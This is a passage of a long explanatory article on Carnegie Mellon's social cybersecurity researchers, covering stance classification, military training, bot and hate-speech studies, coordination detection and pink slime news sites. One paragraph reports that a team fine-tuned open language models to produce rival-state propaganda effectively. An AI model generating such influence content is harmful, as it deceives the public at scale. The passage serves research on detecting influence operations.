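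Cruickshank and Ng also trained some of the models further on five datasets and tested them on the sixth. The extra training usually lowered their scores. With the same prompt, Flan-UL2 fell from 0.68 to 0.47 on SemEval2016. One likely reason is that stance means different things in different datasets. In some it is whether a tweet supports a rumour, and in others it is whether the tweet's author likes a politician. The Mistral model was an exception on phemerumors, where it rose from 0.29 to 0.45, well above the older model.

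Cruickshank and Ng also report that accuracy was far higher when a model gave a clear label, with many scores of 99% or 100%. Those figures can't be accuracy, because Flan-UL2 almost always gave a clear label yet never scored above 0.69 overall. They look more like the share of answers that contained a valid label. Elsewhere, Cruickshank and Ng say that only 50.8% of the valid answers were correct.

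These models are far weaker than those of 2026, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The problem with human labels remains. Annotators marked one tweet neutral although its writer denied a rumour that the footballer Michael Essien had Ebola, so a better model that labelled it correctly would lose a point.

Cruickshank has since worked on how far to trust such labels. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper in IEEE Access on "ensemble-based" measures of uncertainty in language model classification. An ensemble is a set of classifiers that label the same text. If all five classifiers in an ensemble label a post "against", an analyst has some reason to accept the label, but if they split three to two, a person should probably read the post. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models learned from similar data, since they may all make the same mistake. *Iain Cruickshank* also lists a 2025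 paper on whether political bias affects language models' stance labels, and a dataset of stances towards the US military in YouTube comments.

### What Beskow says about AI in the Army

Beskow's public remarks are mostly about practical obstacles. On the Inside West Point podcast, he described an intelligence organisation that asked for help with its data and, weeks later, wheeled out a filing cabinet, whose contents he spent days digitising. He pointed out that the Army's roughly 60,000 intelligence analysts already judge material all day. He argued that if they recorded those judgements in a consistent form, the Army would have the labelled examples that classifiers need.

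He had helped the Army Science Board, an advisory body, to test generative AI for use in command posts. He said the plans written by the models of about 2023 were "usually awful", because the models could not properly analyse terrain and weather and tended to copy plans they had seen. He judged them better than soldiers at the standard paragraphs of an order, which people forget to include.

Beskow said that the United States would not let a machine pull the trigger, "at least right now". His centre was working on AI that helps a person recognise an attacking drone and fire sooner. He agreed with the host's suggestion that the human might become the weakest link. In his account, a person stays in charge but has less and less time to question the machine's output.

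He was most worried about propaganda. Before ChatGPT, he said, a bot army could spread messages automatically but needed warehouses of people to write anything subtle. His team trained openly available models on propaganda from rival states and found that the models could produce more of it very effectively. Over about a year, one foreign model began to refuse such requests, using ChatGPT's usual wording. The team suspected that its makers were training it on ChatGPT's output, but could not prove it.

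### Other officers and defence staff

The later careers of the other students are less well documented. McCulloh kept publishing with Carley after he returned to West Point. Her CV, Carnegie Mellon University's *Kathleen Mary Carley*, lists their 2011 report on detecting change in social networks, which followed earlier reports on al-Qaeda and a simulated infantry company. Benigni went to Army Futures Command. Jacobs was a data scientist at the Department of Defense while working on her doctorate, according to the Journal of Information Warfare's undated *Charity S. Jacobs*. Blane published a chapter with Ng and Carley in 2023 on the manoeuvres people used to spread messages for and against COVID-19 vaccines.

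Some of these officers now help train newer students. Beskow, for example, sat on the thesis proposal committee for Hicks (2024), a doctoral student of Carley's who was working on detecting BEND manoeuvres.

### OMEN and military training

The group also teaches people in the armed forces who never enrol for a doctorate. Much of this teaching is part of OMEN, an Office of Naval Research project that gives military analysts tools and training for social media. Selected events are listed below.

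| Date | Audience or event | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Army War College | Four courses on network analysis and social cybersecurity |
| 2018 | II Marine Expeditionary Force | Course on social media analytics |
| 2018 | NATO's Trident Juncture exercise | Remote support |
| 2021 | US European Command | OMEN course on network analysis for BEND |
| 2022–2023 | Camp Pendleton, Camp Smith and Washington | OMEN assessments |
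| 2024 | Marine base at Twentynine Palms | Course on network analysis and BEND assessment |
| 2025 | Participants from five countries, in Orlando | TOTO training event |

In *Maneuvering in the Social Media Space* (2023), Borders, Ross and Williams describe how they built a scale for judging OMEN analysts. They started with 106 skills, drawn partly from a BEND handbook and notes from an earlier exercise, and merged them into 59. For each skill they wrote descriptions of five levels of performance, from novice to expert. An observer watches the analysts at work and picks the matching descriptions on a tablet.

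The scale measures how well people do the job. Borders and colleagues have a category called "measures of effectiveness", but they use it to rate whether the team performs its tasks correctly, so a team could get the highest score for a campaign that changed nobody's mind.

The Orlando event, in March 2025, was the first of its kind to use only synthetic data, according to Carnegie Mellon University's IDeaS Center. The university created the data, and participants analysed posts as they appeared. Synthetic posts are useful for teaching because the organisers know which accounts are part of the campaign and can mark the answers, and because nobody has to study real people's messages. However, participants may learn to find the manoeuvres that the designers put in, which may be tidier than real ones.

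### Did the work change doctrine?

Carley states in her CV that her work "has led to changes in doctrine in the US military". The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the individual services publish doctrine, the official guidance on how a force operates. The best evidence would be a manual that uses BEND or cites her research, but she doesn't name one alongside the claim.

The courses and exercises show that officers learned the methods, but not that they took them into service. Reports of the software's use don't show this either. Navy SBIR, the Navy's research programme for small businesses, reports that military exercises including DEFENDER-Europe 21 used the technology, and that Carley's company won a Navy training contract in 2022. The *Military Review* article recommends policy changes and carries a notice that its views are not official.

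In the clearest documented link between doctrine and the group's work, doctrine influenced the research. Borders and colleagues took their definitions of planning, operations and assessment from Joint Chiefs publications, and checked their scale against Navy Department training manuals. Carley may still be right that the research influenced doctrine, since manuals don't always credit their sources, but the public evidence for its influence on training is much stronger.

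### Methods that work both ways

Like BEND, OMEN can be used for attack as well as defence, and its stated aims include both. Carley describes it in her CV as a system for recognising online harms and learning how to respond. Borders and colleagues describe it as a capability for "planning, conducting, and assessing effective information maneuvers", with tools to change perceptions and behaviour as well as to counter disinformation.

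Beskow and Carley acknowledge part of this in *Military Review*, writing that APIs serve both offensive and defensive operations. They also discuss Russian researchers who build mathematical models of how rumours spread. The researchers call their work defensive, but Beskow and Carley assume that Russia uses it to attack, and a Russian reader could make the same assumption about BEND.

On the Inside West Point podcast, Beskow replied in terms of national values, saying that as far as he knew from his own work, the United States had no bot armies manipulating other societies. That is a narrower claim than saying it runs no covert influence operations. DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, investigated some by contractors with links to the Pentagon. Even if Beskow is right, he was describing a policy choice that a later government could change.

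Cruickshank and Ng discuss a related danger, that a censor could use stance classification to find everyone who holds a certain view. They argue that the benefits of accurate classification outweigh the possible misuse, and that the usual precautions for classifying text apply here. They don't say how those precautions would restrain a government that wanted to censor.

The risk probably differs between methods. An experienced propagandist learns little from a published list of sixteen manoeuvres. Software that measures whether a manoeuvre has drawn a group together is more useful, because it lets the propagandist see what works and try again.

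### After the US cuts

The government that paid for much of this work has since cut back its civilian efforts against foreign influence and dismantled the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which dealt with foreign propaganda. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, accuses the centre of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped to run the research partnership that received the centre's tips, replies that 13 of the 15 relevant tips mentioned foreign state media and that the centre did not ask for censorship in any of them. DiResta has a stake in the dispute, but has linked to the full documents.

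Researchers have also lost data. Platforms used to release posts from the influence operations they had removed, which let outsiders check who was behind them and whether anyone had paid attention. Beskow and Carley trained BotHunter partly on accounts from one known Russian operation. Without new releases, their successors have fewer confirmed examples to learn from.

The effect of the cuts on military demand is less clear. The Orlando event shows that some training continued into the spring of 2025, but one event is little evidence about the following year. The armed forces may also face less political resistance than civilian agencies. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, and Rogers welcomed the exposure. That suggests officials still accept work aimed at foreign accounts, which is most of what the Army and Navy say they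 want from these methods.

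## Research carried into universities and companies

Uyheng and Magelinski also studied foreign accounts for the armed forces before one went to a university and the other to industry. The Office of Naval Research funded them and several colleagues to examine the Twitter discussion of Trident Juncture, a large NATO exercise in and around Norway in 2018.

### Twitter during a NATO exercise

In *Interoperable pipelines for social cyber-security*, Uyheng, Magelinski, Villa-Cox and colleagues (2020) argue that analysts should link their tools in a pipeline so that each program can use the others' results. They combined machine learning, network analysis and natural language processing, then looked more closely at influential accounts and at parts of the network, including one made up of accounts that had interacted with Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. They used BotHunter to label bots in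 that part, treating its predictions conservatively.

They found significant bot activity that aimed to discredit NATO and targeted important allied countries. The aim is an inference, since a bot score cannot show intent. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that works on strategic communications, described Twitter messaging before the exercise as "subdued". Both findings can be true, because bots can make up much of a small conversation, and the exercise may have drawn more attention once it began. But the centre's finding is a reason to doubt that there was a large volume of propaganda.

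### Uyheng's work on hate speech

Uyheng used a similar pipeline to study hate speech in the first months of the pandemic. For *Bots and online hate during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Uyheng and Carley (2020) collected tweets with the hashtags #COVID19US and #COVID19PH from 5 March to 19 May 2020. The data included 12 million tweets from 1.6 million accounts for the United States and 15 million from 1 million accounts for the Philippines.

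Uyheng and Carley began with Netmapper, a program that counts certain kinds of words in each tweet, such as pronouns, insults and names for groups of people. A random forest, the same type of model as BotHunter, used the counts to label the tweet as hate speech, offensive speech or ordinary speech. Hate speech attacks a group, so swearing that targets no group would only be offensive. BotHunter then scored the accounts. Finally, ORA built a network for each day from retweets, mentions, replies and quotes, which let the researchers see where the bots and the hate speech were in the network.

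The hate speech classifier had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for randomly shuffling the correct labels. Shuffling can only score that high if about three quarters of the tweets have the same label, so giving every tweet that label would score about 0.76, only about 0.08 below the classifier. The scores come from a standard collection of labelled tweets, and don't show how well the classifier recognises hate in Philippine languages such as Tagalog and Cebuano.

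In both countries, more bot activity went with more hate, especially in dense, isolated groups. The hate was mostly racial in the United States and political in the Philippines. The link with bots is a correlation, so bots may make groups more hateful, or their owners may send them to groups that are already hateful.

In a follow-up, *Characterizing network dynamics of online hate communities around the COVID-19 pandemic*, Uyheng and Carley (2021) split each day's network into clusters. Average hate scores stayed fairly steady, but hateful groups became more organised during March and then slowly dispersed. The most hateful clusters tended to be small, isolated and hierarchical. They also fitted a model from epidemiology:

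I = (R₀ / (1 + d)ᵗ)ᵗ

Here I is the total number of hateful tweets by day t, R₀ is how fast the number grows at first, and d is how quickly that growth slows. R₀ for hate speech was about the same as the 1.65 to 2.06 that earlier research had found for other information about COVID-19 on Twitter. The similarity may have little to do with hate, because one of their cut-offs counted the top-scoring half of all tweets as hateful and average scores barely changed, so hateful tweets would have accumulated about as fast as tweets in general.

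Uyheng later got different results for the structure of hateful groups in *The Role of Narratives and Networks in the Spread of Online Hate*, which compares the start of the pandemic in the Philippines with the country's 2022 presidential election. Hateful groups tried to reach the mainstream in both cases, and he suggests they wanted to influence the wider discussion at a critical time. The groups were denser and more hierarchical during the election, perhaps because the political camps had had years to form. A moderator who looked only for small, isolated clusters could have missed them.

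Bots mostly joined in political and religious hate, while humans were more likely to post anti-Chinese messages during the pandemic. Many who posted these messages believed that President Duterte's government valued Chinese lives above Filipino ones. Uyheng thinks such stories of injustice help hatred spread by making it look justified. His thesis takes its title from the two mechanisms he studied, narratives and networks.

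### Return to Ateneo

Uyheng earned his first degrees, in psychology and mathematics, at Ateneo de Manila University. He is now an assistant professor in its psychology department and co-directs the Political Psychology of Democratization Laboratory. He had already worked on Philippine politics during his doctorate, when he also published on Duterte's swearing and on how Filipinos remember the Marcos dictatorship.

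Uyheng gave a public lecture at Ateneo on 26 January, probably in 2026. Asia Research News' *Ateneo Breakthroughs sparks discussion on disinformation and online hate* doesn't give the year, but he finished his doctorate in 2024, and 26 January 2025 was a Sunday. He said that bots and coordinated accounts can speed up division, but that some surges of emotion come largely from ordinary people. He compared inauthentic accounts to "gasoline" on an existing fire.

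His own research gives this view some support. He found that humans were the more likely source of anti-Chinese hate, and if he is right, removing every bot would leave much of that hate in place. He also wrote a 2021 paper with Ng and Carley on bots in Singapore's election, titled "Active, aggressive, but to little avail".

He was nevertheless fairly hopeful. He said that stories of cooperation are associated with better results in a crisis, and that changing who talks to whom can change the stories groups tell about each other. Better results could also lead to stories of cooperation, because people may find it easier to talk of unity when a crisis is going well.

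### Finding accounts that act together

People can also run a campaign without bots by agreeing on what to post and when. Each account may look normal until an analyst compares it with the others. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (Magelinski, Ng and Carley, 2022) describes a method for finding accounts that use the same hashtag, share the same web address or mention the same person within five minutes of each other.

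Suppose three accounts, Hana, Ivo and Jun, post about the swimming pool:

| Time | Account | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1:04 | Hana | #SaveThePool |
| 1:06 | Ivo | #SaveThePool |
| 1:20 | Ivo | Link to a petition |
| 1:23 | Jun | Link to a petition |

The program links Hana to Ivo in a network for hashtags, and Ivo to Jun in a network for web addresses. Each further match strengthens a link. Cruickshank's multi-view clustering then puts all three accounts in one group, although Hana and Jun never did the same thing. The modularity formula from Cruickshank's work gives a single group a score of 0 over the two networks, and any split a score of −0.5 or less.

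Earlier methods cut the day into fixed slots, such as 1:00 to 1:05 and 1:05 to 1:10. They would miss the match between Hana and Ivo, who posted two minutes apart but in different slots. Two posts g minutes apart fall into the same five-minute slot with probability 1 − g/5. This probability averages one half over gaps from zero to five minutes, so fixed slots miss about half the matches if people post evenly through the day.

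Magelinski and colleagues instead slide the window along the timeline. Ten times as many tweets would need a hundred times as many comparisons if every tweet were compared with every other, which would take too long, so they compare only tweets that share a hashtag, web address or mention. With 3.6 million accounts, the program took about 13 seconds to build each network.

### The Reopen America protests

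They tested the method on 9.9 million tweets from April to June 2020, which they had collected with search terms such as "reopen" and "liberate". They wanted to study the American protests against COVID-19 restrictions, but the three clearest campaigns they found had nothing to do with the protests:

- Local accounts of the Australian broadcaster 7News were posting identical stories. Twelve of them shared one message 180 times with the same time stamp.
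- Mexican campaigners wanted their senate to ban single-use plastic.
- Indian tax inspectors wanted the government to let them transfer to other states, where many had families.

These cases show that the method can find accounts that post in sync. The accounts that discussed the protests were much harder to interpret. The best-connected was FedUpUSA, a self-described media account that focused on Michigan. Two accounts strongly linked to it focused on Minnesota and North Carolina. The three often used the same hashtags and mentioned the same people at similar times, but they didn't share any of the same web addresses. They also wrote original posts and replied sensibly to other people, so a bot detector would probably not have flagged them.

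Magelinski and colleagues accept that the three may never have worked together. They chose a five-minute window because they thought users were unlikely to match several times by chance, but very active users easily can. If two strangers each use a protest hashtag 20 times at random moments over ten hours, there are 400 pairs of posts. Each pair has a 1.7% chance of falling within five minutes, so about seven will match. A live event would produce more matches, because people react to it at the same moment. In *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2021) describe trying to give popular hashtags less weight. This removed many accidental links but also obscured the shape of the network.

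They also worried about misuse, because police have used social media to find protest organisers and arrest them beforehand. They argue that their method is safer than a general search for coordination, since genuine organisers are unlikely to coordinate their actions within minutes. Their own results weaken this argument. The Mexican campaigners and the Indian tax inspectors appear to have been genuine, yet some of them posted identical text in the same second, so a government could have used the method to list them.

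Later work offers some evidence that the links are meaningful. Ng and Magelinski (2022), in *Online Synchronization, the Synchronized Action Framework and Case Studies*, describe the framework's use on four American events, including the Capitol riot. Among accounts that matched others in two ways, those that Twitter later suspended had stronger links. Ng and Magelinski also call the FedUpUSA network a "covert coordination campaign", which is a stronger claim than the journal article's evidence supports.

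### Magelinski's thesis and his move to industry

The Reopen America tweets also illustrate a problem that Magelinski took up in his thesis, *Contextualized Conversational Network Dynamics on Social Media* (2023). A search for "reopen" collects tweets about Australian border news and Indian tax inspectors, and an analyst who builds one network from them merges largely unrelated conversations. Magelinski argues that such networks misrepresent how a conversation is structured and who matters in it.

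For example, suppose Kit talks to eight people about the swimming pool and eight others about football. Lou talks to twelve people about the pool, and Mo to twelve about football. Kit has the most contacts in the merged network, with sixteen, but isn't the most important person in either conversation.

Magelinski and Carley used deep learning to separate conversations, then built a network for each. These networks differed greatly from the merged one in their members, structures and central accounts. The criticism of merging conversations applies to much of the group's own work, because even a specific hashtag like #COVID19PH can cover many conversations.

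In the thesis he also used people's descriptions of themselves to test self-categorisation theory, which holds that people act according to the groups they see themselves as part of. He found that the theory extends to very large online communities, with important limitations.

Magelinski now helps build AI tools for security analysts. He gives his job title as Senior Data Scientist for information extraction and generative AI, but doesn't name his employer. He is especially interested in combining language processing with networks to find relationships in large amounts of text, and has recently worked on improving the reliability of systems that use language models. This work continues his technical research, but it isn't clear whether the analysts deal with influence operations or other threats, such as hacking.

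### Babcock and the *Black Panther* stories

Babcock studied responses to false stories. When the film *Black Panther* came out in February 2018, Twitter users spread false reports of racially motivated attacks linked to it. In a paper that year, Babcock, Beskow and Carley examined the false stories and the satirical responses to them. In 2019, Babcock and two other colleagues compared how tweets for and against the false information spread.

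People who correct or mock a rumour usually repeat it, so a program that only counted mentions of the attacks would treat the hoaxers and their critics alike. Magelinski's method could also link the two groups if they used the same hashtag at the same time, and he and his colleagues found strong links between accounts with opposing views. An analyst therefore needs to know an account's stance before treating it as part of a campaign.

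Babcock later collected the Reopen America tweets, and Magelinski and colleagues thank him for doing so. Little public information is available about what he has done since leaving the group.

### Ng and the false local newspapers

Ng, like several of the Army officers, came to the group from a defence agency. From 2017 to 2021 she was a senior engineer at Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency, where she led the development of an intelligence system that analysed about 700,000 records an hour and was in use during the 2018 summit of Southeast Asian leaders. The agency then supported her doctorate with a fellowship.

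During her doctorate, Ng presented research to Singapore's defence and communications ministries. She also developed an index that combines several kinds of synchronised behaviour. The group built it into ORA, so analysts who can't write their own programs can detect coordination. Her book *Bot, Bias and Influence* was due out in 2026.

Her recent work includes a study of "pink slime" sites, named after a meat by-product, which pose as local newspapers while publishing partisan or automatically generated articles. Williams (2026) reports in *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* that the researchers collected 14,581 ads from 310 Facebook pages. The ads linked to 383 web domains, most of them connected with pink slime. Spending on Facebook ads for such sites rose from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions before the 2020 and 2024 elections.

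The researchers looked at who paid for the ads, where the ads led and whom they reached. A bot detector would be of little use, because an advertiser can pay Facebook to show people a post. The sites focused more on swing states in important election years. Left-leaning sites targeted more women and got more views from people under 55, while right-leaning sites targeted more men and got more views from people over 55. The age difference may not have been deliberate, since views also depend on who uses Facebook and how it distributes ads.

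The operators also shared articles in Facebook groups for particular communities. Ng calls these groups "a great proxy for the local populace", and says that sharing there lets the sites draw on members' existing trust in one another. One company, Metric Media, runs about a thousand sites. Its Scranton Reporter covers part of a closely fought congressional district in Pennsylvania, and has run many articles about the Republican incumbent's work on federal grants but none about the race as a whole.

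Carley thinks such sites could have a disproportionate effect on people's beliefs because many readers prefer local newspapers to national ones. The advertising data can't test this, since a view doesn't show that someone read the article, believed it or voted differently.
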